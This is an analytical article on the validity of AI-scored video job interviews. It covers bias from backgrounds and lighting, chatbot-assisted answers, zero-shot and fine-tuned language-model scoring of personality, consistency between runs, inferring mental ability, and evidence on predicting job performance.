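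Hickman's team avoided the first step by using software that measures muscle movements without naming emotions. Their models learned directly which movements went with raters' judgments, so the team didn't need to assume that a smile means happiness. This partly answers Barrett, but the raters may have relied on the folk beliefs that Barrett criticises, and the models would then have learned those beliefs from the ratings. The team also brought emotions back in when explaining the results. They interpreted the stretched, parted lips in the emotional stability models as a sign of tension because psychologists have linked one of the two movements to fear.

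Hu and colleagues, by contrast, centre their method on emotion. They argue that a person may claim to be confident while a hesitant voice and tense face suggest otherwise, so a system that processes only the transcript will overrate their extraversion. That can happen, but many outgoing people are nervous in interviews, and the recording doesn't show how they behave elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with Hu's, acknowledge a similar problem. They suggest that voice and face did poorly alone in their benchmark because these signals can reflect a passing mood or the recording conditions.

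HireVue, the best-known vendor, announced in January 2021, along with the results of an outside audit, that it had removed visual analysis, including analysis of faces, from its assessments. It said that visual data now added little because language processing had improved. This explanation also suited a company under heavy public criticism, but later evidence supports it. Liff and colleagues' models used only transcripts, and their scores still agreed well with those of raters who had watched the videos.

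### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

In 2021 journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested software from Retorio, a Munich start-up that scored the Big Five from video. They did roughly what the Standards mean by checking the response process, and changed one thing at a time. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable to AI* reported the main results:

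| Change | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| A white actress put on glasses | Less conscientious |
| The same actress wore a headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| The journalists darkened a video of a Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| The journalists put art or a bookshelf behind an Asian man | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |
| The journalists altered the sound | Little effect |

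Retorio replied that the assessment takes such factors into account, as happens in a normal job interview.

The experiment involved a handful of people and one company's software as it was in early 2021, so it can't show how large the effects are for applicants in general. The actress can't have given exactly the same performance each time, so some of the difference between her scores with and without glasses may be ordinary variation between takes. Such variation can't explain the changes in score when the video was darkened or a background was added, because the person's behaviour stayed the same. Even this small experiment therefore shows that a score can depend on what is behind the person.

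Retorio's reply is a very weak defence of a personality score. Interviewers do notice clothes and rooms, but employers have spent decades structuring interviews to reduce such influences. The reply makes sense only if the score is meant to predict the impression an applicant makes. But Retorio markets the output as a behavioural personality profile and says in its *AI video interview* that it shows how well someone matches a team and its tasks "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity". That claim is hard to reconcile with a profile that changes when someone darkens a video of a Black woman.

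University of Cambridge researchers later built a public demonstration of the problem, the *Personality Machine*. Users can change the lighting, put on glasses or apply a filter and watch their Big Five scores move. The demonstration illustrates how image-based scoring can behave, but because it runs on the researchers' own tool, it doesn't show how any particular vendor's system behaves.

A developer could run a much better test than the journalists did, and fairly cheaply. The developer would make altered copies of several hundred real recordings (darker, blurrier, with another background, with glasses added), score all the versions, and report the average change, the spread of the changes and the share of people who cross the employer's pass mark. The average alone could hide large effects. If a bookshelf raised half of the scores by five points and lowered the other half by five, the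 average change would be zero although the bookshelf affected every applicant. A buyer could reasonably refuse any system that uses the picture until the vendor supplies these figures.

Scoring only the transcript prevents lighting and furniture from affecting the score, but the microphone and the applicant's accent can still affect it through transcription errors.

### Coached, rehearsed and AI-written answers

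Applicants control their words more easily than anything else in the recording, so scores that rely on words may be easy to fake. An applicant who learned that longer answers, longer words and stories about helping people go with higher scores could produce all three after an afternoon's practice. Hickman and colleagues, who list these cues, give resistance to faking as a reason for developing automated interviews, though no one has shown that the interviews are harder to fake than questionnaires. The argument is that interviews measure behaviour, whereas anyone filling in a questionnaire can tick "strongly agree" next to "I am always prepared".

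Some preparation is harmless or even informative. An applicant who thinks of good examples beforehand gives the model more to work with, and a conscientious person is probably more likely to bother. Research that Hickman's team cites found that people who rate themselves as conscientious use more honest and less deceptive self-promotion in interviews. Preparation becomes a problem when the answers no longer describe the applicant. Even in the mock interviews, where little was at stake, the researchers excluded two online workers who had read their responses from a website.

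Chatbots have made that kind of answer much easier to get. Job platforms in German-speaking countries report that applicants already use AI tools on about half of all applications, though this covers CVs and cover letters, not interviews. For video interviews, the most direct evidence comes from *ChatGPT, can you take my job interview?* (Canagasuriam and Lukacik, 2025), an experiment that randomly assigned people to answer questions unaided, to read out ChatGPT's answers word for word, or to adapt answers that ChatGPT had written with their own background in mind. Raters gave both ChatGPT groups considerably higher marks for content and overall performance. Marks for delivery didn't differ between the groups, but raters judged the ChatGPT users less honest.

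The raters in that experiment were people, so the effect on software could be larger or smaller. It would be a mistake to assume it's smaller, because models trained on raters' scores give high scores to the same content, and a model limited to the transcript can't use the cues that made the raters doubt the speakers' honesty unless they show in the wording. That is one reasonable argument for keeping voice and video, but detecting that someone is reading aloud is a separate task from measuring their personality. People also read aloud for good reasons, such as anxiety or a speech impairment.

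Distortion does the most damage when only some applicants distort their answers. If everyone's score rose by the same amount, the ranking wouldn't change. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10, and one applicant in five uses a chatbot and gains 8 points from it. If the employer invites the top 20%, about 40% of the chatbot users get through, compared with 15% of everyone else. The users take about two-fifths of the places, and some of them displace people who would have outscored them if nobody had used a chatbot.

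The problem would remain even if most applicants read out answers from the same few chatbots. Their answers would become more alike, and the remaining differences would partly reflect who had the better tool or wrote the better prompt. Scores could rise for everyone while containing less information about the applicants.

Employers have some control over this through the design of the interview. Allowing one attempt per answer, as in AVI-Personality, leaves people less time to polish or script a response than letting them re-record, as Hickman's students could. The type of question may also matter, since Hickman and colleagues cite evidence that people manage impressions more when describing past behaviour than when responding to a hypothetical situation. To measure how much this affects its scores, a vendor could have the same people answer once honestly and once with a chatbot's help, then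 report the average gain and how much the ranking changes.

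## Scores given by general-purpose language models

Developers can now score an interview without training a model for it. They give a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4, a transcript of the applicant's answers and a written prompt, and the model returns a score for a trait such as extraversion or teamwork. The prompt usually defines the trait, describes the scale and lists the interview questions. Researchers call the method zero-shot scoring when the prompt contains no rated interviews as examples. Some systems add written descriptions of the applicant's voice and facial movements, which other software produces from the recording.

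Scoring interviews with a general-purpose language model is far cheaper than collecting human ratings. In *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews*, 31 people spent more than 1,400 hours rating 685 mock interviews, at a cost of over €10,000. GPT-4 scored the same interviews in under four hours for less than €50.

### Agreement without training

Agreement with human ratings is stronger evidence of validity for a language model that has never processed those ratings than for a model trained on them, because the language model can't have learned the raters' shared habits from them.

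A language model's scores still aren't fully independent of human ratings. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which contains the same popular beliefs about personality that raters hold, so the model and the raters can make the same mistake. The scores also become less independent if a developer keeps rewriting the prompt until they match a set of ratings, because this is a slow form of training. The developer then needs new ratings to test the final prompt.

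This independence comes with less control over the scores. A conventional trained model is a fixed formula, so it gives a transcript the same score every time, whereas a language model's score depends on the wording of the prompt and can differ between two runs on the same transcript. The company that supplies the language model can also replace it.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 685 interviews

The most thorough early test used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Applicants for a fictitious management traineeship answered eight questions on video, four aimed at extraversion and four at conscientiousness. The researchers told the models to act as a personality psychologist, specified which trait each question was about, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 with reasons. Four trained observers rated each person from the videos. For comparison, the researchers also trained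 a small neural network on the same transcripts and tested it by cross-validation.

The table shows the error-based R², which falls below zero when a model's errors are larger than those from giving everyone the average rating.

| | Observers, extraversion | Observers, conscientiousness | Self-report, extraversion | Self-report, conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .40 | .08 | .10 | below 0 |
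| GPT-4 | .53 | .11 | .18 | below 0 |
| Trained network | .36 | .23 | .09 | .03 |

On extraversion, both language models seem to outperform a network trained on these interviews. Most of that advantage probably comes from the spread of their scores. The error-based R² equals 2*rs* − *s*² − *b*², where *r* is the correlation between the model's scores and the observers' ratings, *s* is the standard deviation of the model's scores divided by that of the observers' ratings, and *b* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the observers' ratings.

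The standard deviation was .83 for the observers' extraversion ratings and .55 for GPT-4's scores, so *s* is .66. GPT-4's average was .14 higher, so *b* is .17. Its R² of .53 then implies a correlation of about .75, which is impressive for a model that was not trained on these interviews. The same calculation gives about .73 for the trained network, whose scores had a standard deviation of only .26, and about .69 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 and the network therefore ranked people almost equally well, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than the network despite having a higher R².

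The language models did much worse at predicting recruiters' ratings of four competencies and of overall interview performance, where every R² was below zero. Because a model with a negative R² can still rank people usefully, the researchers also simulated a selection. When the employer wanted fewer than ten people, under 10% of the language models' picks matched the recruiters'. The overlap passed half only when the employer wanted more than 200 of the 685 people, and at 200, random picks would match 29% of the time. Compared with the language models, the trained network picked fewer people whom the recruiters would have rejected. However, the recruiters' ratings were a weak benchmark, since the average of two recruiters' ratings had a reliability of only .56.

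Women scored higher than men on extraversion in every source, by *d* = .10 in self-reports, .31 in both the observers' ratings and GPT-4's scores, .37 in GPT-3.5's scores and .44 in the trained network's. The observers also rated more attractive people as more extraverted (a correlation of .25), with attractiveness rated from a few short snippets. The correlation was about half as large (.12) for GPT-4, which had only the transcript, and for self-reports.

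GPT-4 also wrote reasons for its scores. These resembled the extraversion and conscientiousness items of a HEXACO questionnaire much more than its agreeableness or openness items. The researchers take this as a sign that the explanations fit psychological theory. The resemblance is little evidence of how GPT-4 arrived at the scores, because the prompt named the two traits and its answer template put the ratings before the reasons. A language model produces text in order, so a reason written after a rating can't have influenced it.

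### The prompt is part of the test

The same study varied how much the prompt said about each question. HEXACO divides every trait into narrower facets, such as organisation and diligence within conscientiousness. GPT-4's R² against the observers changed as follows:

| What the prompt said about each question | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .63 | about 0 |
| Which trait it was about | .53 | .11 |
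| Which facet it was about, with a separate rating for each facet | .55 | .41 |

With the same transcripts and model, changing the prompt improved the conscientiousness score from worthless to fairly good. Agreement with self-reported extraversion also rose, from .13 with no information in the prompt to .35 with facets. No prompt was best for everything, since GPT-4 rated extraversion most accurately without any hints. The researchers suggest that signs of extraversion appear in all the answers, but signs of conscientiousness mainly in answers to questions about it. A vendor can therefore validate only a particular combination of model, prompt and trait, not GPT-4 as a personality test in general.

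Scores also depend on settings outside the prompt, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, from 0 (almost none) to 2. As the researchers raised the temperature, GPT-4's extraversion scores agreed better with the observers' scores but became less consistent between interviews. For conscientiousness, R² was negative at every temperature below 1, perhaps partly because low temperatures can make scores cluster on a few values.

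Language models have scored some other interviews poorly, and an unsuitable prompt is one possible cause. In *E-AVI*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2026) tested five models on RecruitView, a public set of 2,011 recorded answers with human ratings on 12 dimensions. Without training, the models' rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from −.42 to .04. GPT-4o had the lowest correlation, meaning it tended to score people higher when the raters scored them lower. On interviews with hotel staff in southern China, its correlation was .33.

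RecruitView has no written scoring rules, and the prompt asked for twelve numbers in a fixed order without describing what a high score looks like. This lack of guidance could explain a correlation near zero, but it doesn't so easily explain a negative one. Adding three rated videos as examples hardly helped GPT-4o (−.34). An employer who trusted a capable model to give sensible scores would have tended to reject the better-rated people.

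### Two runs on one transcript

The GPT study scored every transcript twice with each language model and correlated the two sets of scores. It also scored 145 people who repeated the interview 7 to 24 months later.

| | Same transcript twice, extraversion | Same transcript twice, conscientiousness | New interview, extraversion | New interview, conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .68 | .48 | .48 | .19 |
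| GPT-4 | .79 | .61 | .59 | .39 |
| Trained network | 1 | 1 | .58 | .40 |

With a correlation of .61 between runs, about 29% of the people GPT-4 placed in the top half for conscientiousness would fall into the bottom half on the next run, even though they had said nothing different. The change would come from the model, not from the person or the recording, so an applicant who lost out because of it would have a fair complaint.

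Run-to-run error is also the easiest kind to remove, because a developer can run the model several times and average the results. By the formula for averaging recordings, five runs would raise the .61 to about .89 if the runs' errors are independent. Averaging would also raise the correlation between interviews. Dividing that correlation by the correlation between runs estimates what it would be without run-to-run error, and gives about .64 for conscientiousness and .75 for extraversion. These rough estimates suggest that much of GPT-4's apparent inconsistency over time came from the model and could have been removed by averaging.

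GPT-4's most stable score was for overall interview performance, at .83 between runs and .85 between interviews, but its R² against the recruiters' ratings was negative. Something about how these people answered stayed steady over many months, but the recruiters were evidently rating something else, or at least using a different scale.

### Replacing the model

A supplier can withdraw or update a language model, and an employer may switch to a cheaper one. Validation evidence collected before the change then describes software that is no longer in use.

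Shan and colleagues provide some evidence of how much scores depend on the choice of model. They had three open models from different companies score the same descriptions of people, with the temperature set to 0. On the AVI-Personality interviews, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from .53 to .74. At .53, about a third of the people in one model's top half would be in the other's bottom half. Single-model agreement, an index that also falls when some models give higher scores than others, was only .27 for the trait on which the models agreed least.

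Updating one supplier's model would probably change scores less than switching suppliers, but a vendor can't know that without checking. It could set aside a few hundred rated interviews, score them again after every change, and compare the ranking, average and spread of the scores with the earlier ones. An open model avoids some of the problem because the vendor can keep its own copy indefinitely.

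### A chatbot that interviews in writing

The best evidence for scoring job interviews with a language model that hasn't been trained for the task comes from *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*. A chatbot asked 130 students and 88 working adults 15 questions about past behaviour, three for each Big Five trait, and they typed their answers. Three trained raters scored each answer on a five-point scale that described the behaviour at each level. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored the answers using the questions and the same descriptions. The researchers also trained another model to predict the raters' scores from numerical representations of the text.

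The table gives each method's average correlation with the raters on the same trait. It also gives the average correlation between a method's scores for different traits, calculated from the study's published correlations.

| | Agreement with raters, students | Agreement with raters, workers | Between traits, students | Between traits, workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untrained | .68 | .73 | .31 | .49 |
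| Trained model | .55 | .66 | .55 | .75 |
| Human raters | | | .27 | .44 |

Llama's scores agreed with the raters' scores better than the trained model's did, and they distinguished between traits nearly as well as the raters' scores. The trained model's scores for different traits were at least as closely related to each other as to the raters' scores for the same trait. The study reports weak separation between traits across all its methods combined, but the trained model accounts for much of the overlap. Scoring each answer separately against a description of one trait seems to work better than training a model on a few hundred people's ratings.

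Part of the high agreement comes from the study's design. The raters and the software scored only the typed answers and used the same marking scheme. When the researchers tried out the prompt on 203 earlier interviews from Switzerland, Llama's scores had an average correlation of .48 with those of raters who had met the applicants in person. Llama had only translated transcripts of these interviews. The .48 is probably the better guide to how well the software would agree with someone who had watched a video.

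The models' scores agreed only weakly with the participants' own questionnaires, averaging about .20 for the students and .22 for the workers. Agreement was similarly low for the human raters (.23 and .17). Typed answers averaged 48 words, compared with 166 in the spoken interviews, so they provided little evidence for scoring.

Results are more favourable outside job interviews. *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring* used seven commercial models to score streams of thought and daily video diaries, and found that their scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as other people's ratings usually do. Diaries may reveal more than interview answers because the people keeping them are not trying to get a job. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models*, a comparison of methods for measuring psychological attributes in text, also found that language models match or beat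 established trained methods.

### Generous, harsh and bunched scores

*Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models* describes language models as over-lenient. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave high interview scores to many applicants. When the researchers removed the job advertisement from the prompt, the models had less information about what the job required and gave similar, high scores to even more applicants.

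Not all models give generous scores, however. In both samples of the chatbot study, Llama gave lower scores than the raters on four of the five traits and higher scores only on emotional stability. The detailed descriptions of each score level may have lowered its scores, or Llama may score differently from the GPT models.

Generosity or harshness matters most when the employer uses a fixed pass mark, as the students' extraversion scores in the chatbot study illustrate. Suppose the pass mark is 3.5 and the scores follow a bell curve:

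| Who scored | Average | Standard deviation | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.13 | .58 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1, untrained | 2.80 | .71 | 16% |
| Trained model | 3.14 | .14 | 0.5% |

The trained model's average is almost exactly right, but its scores are so close together that nearly everybody fails. Trained models tend to do this because they minimise squared error, and when the text gives only weak clues, scores near the average keep that error low. Rescaling fixes the spread if the developer has some human ratings to rescale to, but it can't separate applicants with the same score, and such ties are common when a language model gives only round numbers.

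### Fine-tuning and the trouble with squared error

Developers can also fine-tune a language model by continuing its training on rated interviews. This brings its scores much closer to the raters', but the agreement is less persuasive than it would be from a model not trained on ratings, because the scores are no longer independent of the raters' judgments. Like other models trained on ratings, a fine-tuned model needs to be checked for whether it distinguishes between traits.

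Two comparisons of trained and untrained scoring use the 646 AVI-Personality participants. *A comparison of supervised machine learning models and large language models*, a proof of concept, gives the trained model words, voice and face but gives the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek only the words, so any gap between them would combine the effects of training and extra input. In a text-only comparison in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the average squared error was .125 for PersonalityLLM, a fine-tuned language model, against .638 for GPT-4 and .769 for DeepSeek-R1, neither of which was fine-tuned.

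Those last two errors are very large. Two unrelated image models in the same benchmark matched each other's errors on every trait, averaging .214, as would happen if both gave everyone about the average rating. If they did, GPT-4's error was three times that of a scorer that ignores the applicant. But an employer can't tell from squared error whether GPT-4 ranked the applicants badly.

A small example shows why. Suppose human raters give four applicants 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0.

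- One scorer gives them 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0. Every score is a point too high, so the average squared error is 1.0, but the order is perfect.
- Another gives all four 3.25. Its average squared error is 0.31, which is 69% lower, and it can't tell any of them apart.

The same problem complicates comparisons between generations of models. In Shan's tests on AVI-Personality, GPT-5 had an average error of .65, higher than those of three much smaller open models (.45 to .52). GPT-5 may have ranked people less accurately, or ranked them better but scored them too low.

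Wang and colleagues report both error and rank correlation, and the two measures support different conclusions about one part of their system. The system first extracts timestamped observations from a recording, such as a long pause or a concrete example, and a trained scorer then combines these with a general numerical summary of the recording. Removing the observations barely changed the average absolute error on RecruitView (.607 to .612) but lowered the rank correlation with the raters from .54 to .44, so a reader who saw only the error would have concluded that the observations added almost nothing.

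With the observations, the system ranked people better than any of the fine-tuned models it was compared with, reaching .54 on RecruitView and .64 on the hotel interviews. The hotel test set contained only about ten people, so the .64 is uncertain. Recruiters can also check the observations against the recordings. Two people did this for 870 observations and judged 81% fully supported and 7% unsupported, with the rest partly supported or overstated. Errors were most common in the visual observations, almost 10% of which were unsupported.

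### Borrowing ratings from another interview

Shan's cross-protocol method gives three language models five rated people from an earlier interview as examples, with no further training. Compared with the same models working without examples, it reduced the average squared error on AVI-Personality by 43.8%, from .405 to .228. In the opposite direction, with examples taken from AVI-Personality, the error fell by 17.0%, from .199 to .165.

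Much of the first reduction may come from learning what human ratings usually look like. Shan and colleagues also tried using the average rating of the five example people as the applicant's score. This gave an error of .291 on AVI-Personality, about two-thirds of the way from .405 to .228. The method's error of .228 is also close to the .214 that a scorer would probably get by giving everyone the average rating, although that figure comes from a smaller test set and such a scorer would need to know the average in advance. The method may well rank people better than this suggests, but squared error doesn't measure ranking.

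The 17.0% reduction is smaller, but copying the examples' ratings alone can't explain it. Averaging those ratings gave an error of .379, nearly double the .199 without examples. Shan and colleagues conclude that the examples work as evidence of how people judge behaviour, and that the ratings themselves don't carry over from one person to another.

Examples from AVI-Personality helped only if another language model had first rewritten the old answers to fit the new questions. With the original answers, the error rose to .424, more than twice the error with no examples. In the other direction, the original answers reduced the error slightly, from .405 without examples to .364, while the rewritten answers reduced it to .228. The method therefore relies heavily on the rewriting, so the scoring models compare each applicant with answers that nobody gave. A vendor using this method would need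 people to check that the rewritten answers still deserve their ratings.

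## Inferring mental ability from interview answers

Researchers can measure mental ability, unlike personality, with questions that have right answers. People in AVI-Personality recorded interviews and also took a mental ability test, in which one item asked for a fifth of a quarter of a ninth of 900 (the answer is 5).

Ability tests measure maximal performance, meaning what people can do when they know they are being tested and try their best. Personality questionnaires measure typical performance, meaning what people usually do. An interview mixes the two. Applicants try hard, but to make a good impression, and the questions are mostly about their usual behaviour. For example, AVI-Personality included the question "How would your best friend describe you?" A brilliant engineer and a mediocre one can both answer that fully in plain words, and the question never gets hard enough for one of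 them to fail.

Any sign of ability therefore has to come from how people answer. *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability* (Hung, Suen and colleagues, 2026) lists reasoning, coherence, organisation and fluency as possible indirect signs. An able person with no reason to show off may display very little of them.

### Tested ability and apparent intellect

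Three related attributes come up in this research:

- General mental ability is the capacity to reason, learn and solve problems that shows across very different tasks. People who do well on number series also tend to do well on word problems, and a total score estimates what the tasks have in common.
- Verbal ability is narrower. In a reading experiment, *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024), the researchers measured it with one test of word knowledge and another of reasoning in words.
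- Observer-rated intellect is how intelligent someone seems to strangers. Researchers call such judgments "zero acquaintance". Personality psychologists also use "intellect" for part of the openness trait, so the word straddles ability and personality.

The main study of all three attributes is *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025), by the team that tested IBM's Watson on interviews. They trained models to predict each attribute in two samples of mock video interviews. The words people spoke predicted ability best, and voice and face added nothing. The researchers recommend that developers use only words to assess ability. This result is firmer than the one for personality, where voice and face do seem to carry some information about extraversion.

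The models for general mental ability, verbal ability and intellect picked up similar behaviour, although they were trained on different labels. The three scores would therefore probably give an employer much the same information. The intellect models' scores agreed more closely with other measures of ability, and predicted outcomes better, than the observers' ratings the models were trained on. But evidence of their discriminant validity was limited, because the scores were not clearly separate from measures of other attributes.

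People can also rate ability from one-way video, though there is little evidence that they do it well. Gorman, Robinson and Gamble (2018), in *An Investigation Into the Validity of Asynchronous Web-Based Video Employment Interview Ratings*, found that ratings of "mental capability" were related to job performance among 75 employed people. However, the participants rated their own performance, and confident speakers might both impress raters and rate their own work highly.

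### How a model can outdo its own teachers

It sounds odd that a model could beat the ratings it was trained to copy. A simple calculation shows how it can happen.

Suppose half the variance in observers' ratings of intellect comes from what applicants say and half from the raters themselves, such as their mood or dislike of an applicant's appearance. If the part due to applicants' answers correlates .50 with an ability test and the part due to raters is unrelated to it, the ratings will correlate .50 × √.50, or about .35, with the test.

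A model that works from transcripts can't learn a rater's mood, because nothing in the words predicts it. Each of its weights is also estimated from hundreds of people, so one rater's harshness towards one applicant mostly cancels out. If the model perfectly recovered the half of the variance in ratings that isn't rater error, its scores would correlate .50 with the mental ability test, compared with .35 for the raters' scores, but they would correlate only .71 with the raters' scores. A developer who judged the model by its agreement with raters would miss the improvement.

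With these numbers, the model predicts test scores better than the raters do only if its scores correlate more than .71 with the part of the ratings that comes from applicants' words. At .60, its correlation with the test would be only .30, lower than the raters'. The threshold is the square root of the ratings' reliability, so more reliable raters are harder to outperform. A panel with a reliability of .80 would raise the threshold to .89. When a model does outperform the ratings, it may therefore be partly because the ratings were noisy.

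The model still learns any habit that the raters share, such as taking a confident speaker to be clever. Suppose the part of the observers' ratings of intellect that comes from applicants' words also correlates .45 with ratings of conscientiousness. The observers' ratings would then correlate .35 with the ability test and .32 with conscientiousness, while the perfect model's scores would correlate .50 and .45. Removing the noise strengthens both the correlation with ability and the unwanted correlation with conscientiousness, which would produce the pattern that Hickman, Tay and Woo found.

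Automated personality scores may in turn partly reflect mental ability. According to SIOP's summary of Hickman's earlier personality study, conscientiousness scores were related to school grades and to scores on the SAT and ACT, the American college admission tests. The models also gave higher conscientiousness scores for longer words, which are as plausible a sign of vocabulary as of diligence.

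Pentland, Wang and Twyman (2025), in *Better job application systems*, argue that developers should train on unbiased, validated labels and use behaviour that is hard to fake. To show that this can work, they built a prototype that estimates general mental ability from recorded interviews. They conclude that systems built this way can make assessment at the application stage more objective. Their advice on labels is sound, and it is easiest to follow for ability, because a test provides a label that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Their advice to use hard-to-fake behaviour is difficult to reconcile with the finding that only words predict ability, since words are the easiest part of an interview to fake.

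### A guess from the CV

AVI-Personality gives researchers a proper test to check interview scores against. Participants took 28 items from the International Cognitive Ability Resource (ICAR), a public-domain test. The organisers of the AVI Challenge, a 2026 competition that uses these recordings, describe its four parts:

| Part | Items | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 16 | Solve short problems in words and numbers |
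| Letter-number series | 4 | Continue a sequence such as K, N, P, S, U (the next letter is X) |
| Matrix reasoning | 4 | Choose the figure that completes a pattern |
| Three-dimensional rotation | 4 | Recognise a cube after someone has turned it |

Zhang and colleagues report an average of 14.5 correct answers and an internal consistency of .82. Blank or timed-out items counted as wrong.

Psychologists reviewed the answers and placed each person at a low, medium or high level, and the competition used these levels rather than the totals directly. The organisers present it as an advantage that the levels reflect more than raw accuracy. This seems to me a measurement mistake, because it reintroduces human judgment into the one label that didn't need it.

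 The three levels also discard information, since someone one answer short of "medium" gets the same label as someone who failed nearly everything.

Hung and colleagues entered the competition and published their results. They trained models on 450 people and checked them on 64 others. For comparison, they also trained a model that used only gender, age, education and years of work experience, which the organisers supply with the recordings.

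| What the model used | People placed at the right level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interview (organisers' baseline) | 26 of 64 | 41% |
| Interview (Hung and colleagues) | 34 of 64 | 53% |
| Four background facts, no interview | 37 of 64 | 58% |

Four facts from an application form predicted mental ability at least as well as six recorded answers did. Hung and colleagues conclude that their result is no evidence of robust inference from interviews, and they suspect that background happened to correlate with ability among the 64 people. That explanation is probably too narrow, because the model learned the link from the 450 people in the training set, and people with more education tend to score higher on ability tests generally. The background facts are evidence about ability, but an employer already has most of them.

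The figures are also very imprecise. A gap of three people means little, and the interview model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 41% to 65%. Hung and colleagues used the same 64 people to choose their models, which tends to inflate the results. If the three levels were equally common, 53% accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about .60 with the test, and 58% to nearly .70, which is implausibly high for predictions based on four facts about a person's background.

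A more useful comparison would measure how much adding the interview to the background facts improves the prediction. Hung and colleagues did not combine the two.

### Vocabulary, schooling and fluency

Critics can object that a score based on words reflects vocabulary, schooling or command of the interview language, and not the ability to reason.

The objection is weakest for vocabulary. Word knowledge is part of verbal ability, and among people who grew up speaking the same language it is a fair sign of general ability too. Relying on vocabulary becomes a problem when a vendor sells the score as general mental ability. The similarity between the models in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?* suggests that a "general" score from an interview is largely a verbal one. Researchers could check this with the ICAR test by seeing whether interview scores predict the 12 items that need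 little language (series, matrices and rotations) nearly as well as they predict the 16 verbal reasoning items.

Schooling is more troublesome because it affects how people sound. In AVI-Personality, education was unrelated to how conscientious people said they were. Yet when observers rated conscientiousness from the two generic questions, education explained 4.7% of the variance not explained by age, gender and ethnicity. The figure was 4.3% for recruiters' ratings of overall interview performance. These effects are modest, but they show that listeners hear education in an answer and credit the speaker with other qualities because of it. When observers rated conscientiousness from the question aimed at it, the figure fell to 0.8% and was no longer significant, so better questions can reduce the effect.

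Ability tests are useful largely because they can find people whose schooling understates their ability, such as an applicant who left school at 16 but reasons better than most graduates. A score that tracks educated speech will tend to miss these people, though it will often be right about others because schooling and ability are correlated.

There is almost no evidence on fluency. Everyone in AVI-Personality was a native English speaker, so the dataset can't show how an able applicant would score when answering in a second language. A developer could find out by interviewing people in their second language and comparing the ability scores inferred from their answers with their results on matrix and rotation items.

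Studying mock interviews instead of real applications is also a bigger problem for measuring ability than for measuring personality, because people show their ability only when they try.

### Against a short ability test

An internal consistency of .82 means, roughly, that a second 28-item test built the same way would correlate .82 with the first. About 81% of people in the top half on one test would also be in the top half on the other. HireVue, which also sells games that test ability, reports that they correlate between .51 and .67 with the ICAR test, which corresponds to about 67% to 73% of people. For the interview model of Hung and colleagues, the percentage would be about 70% if its estimated correlation of .60 were right, and about 58% if its accuracy were at the bottom of the likely range.

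Some vendors also test ability separately from interviews. HireVue measures ability with games, although it has a large business in scoring interviews. In Criteria's *Investment Firm Achieves Faster, Fairer Hiring with Async Video Interviewing*, the customer used an aptitude test alongside AI-scored interviews.

Inferring ability from interview answers takes no extra time from an applicant who is recording an interview anyway. Wonderlic's *Product Updates* reports that the company, a long-established test publisher, is trying out free-text questions whose scores align well with its ability tests and show smaller gaps between groups. It gives no figures, and we would expect a smaller gap from any weaker measure of ability. If a score correlates .50 with the test and nothing else in it differs between groups, its gap will be half as large as the test's, whether or not the score is fairer.

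A chatbot can now solve short test items like the ones above in seconds, but an employer can check finalists' scores with a second, supervised test. An inferred score is harder to check because there is no answer key, and even a supervised repeat of the interview would measure ability only indirectly.

Written or spoken answers may be more valuable for the information that ability tests leave out. Purdue University describes a US Air Force study in which software scored the written applications of officer training applicants. These scores improved predictions of the selection board's scores beyond what mental ability tests and numerical records could predict.

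## Prediction of job performance

The Air Force software predicted what a selection board would think of an applicant, but employers mostly want to know how well the person will do the job. Criterion-related validity is the correlation between a score and an outcome such as sales, customer satisfaction, a supervisor's rating or staying in the job.

Researchers collect this evidence in two ways. In a predictive study, applicants do the interview, the employer hires some of them, and months later the researchers compare the scores with the hires' performance. In a concurrent study, current employees do the interview and the researchers compare their scores with their current performance. Concurrent studies are quicker, but predictive studies are closer to how an employer will use the score. Current employees aren't competing for the job, they have had time to learn it, and some of the weakest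 may have left.

### Corrected and uncorrected figures

Neither design shows how the rejected applicants would have performed. This causes range restriction, meaning that the people in the study vary less than the people who applied. Suppose a score correlates .35 with performance among all applicants and the employer hires the top-scoring half. The standard deviation of scores among the hires is about 60% of that among all applicants, and the correlation falls to about .22. The study therefore underestimates how well the score predicts performance among applicants, because it has no performance data for the low scorers.

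Unreliable ratings of performance lower the correlation too. At a reliability of .60, a correlation of .31 with true performance shows up as .24.

Researchers can correct for both effects, but the result depends heavily on their assumptions. For example, with a rating reliability of .60, an observed correlation of .24 rises to about .48 if the employer hired the top half of applicants by score. It rises to only .31 if the employer hired on other grounds, so that the scores kept their full spread.

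Comparing a corrected validity figure with an uncorrected one is meaningless. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) puts the validity of mental ability tests at about .20 uncorrected and .40 corrected. An interview score with an uncorrected validity of .24 looks better than an ability test when compared with .20, and much worse when compared with .40. HireVue made this kind of comparison in a 2021 white paper, which described its uncorrected correlations as comparable to those in older reviews of structured interviews, whose headline figures are corrected. The comparison put HireVue at a disadvantage, but it still gave buyers no useful information.

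### Five employers

The best evidence on automated interviews comes from Liff and colleagues, who tested HireVue's competency scores on 1,124 people at five US employers. The team had already built the scoring models on transcripts of other applicants' interviews, so the results can't come from overfitting to this sample.

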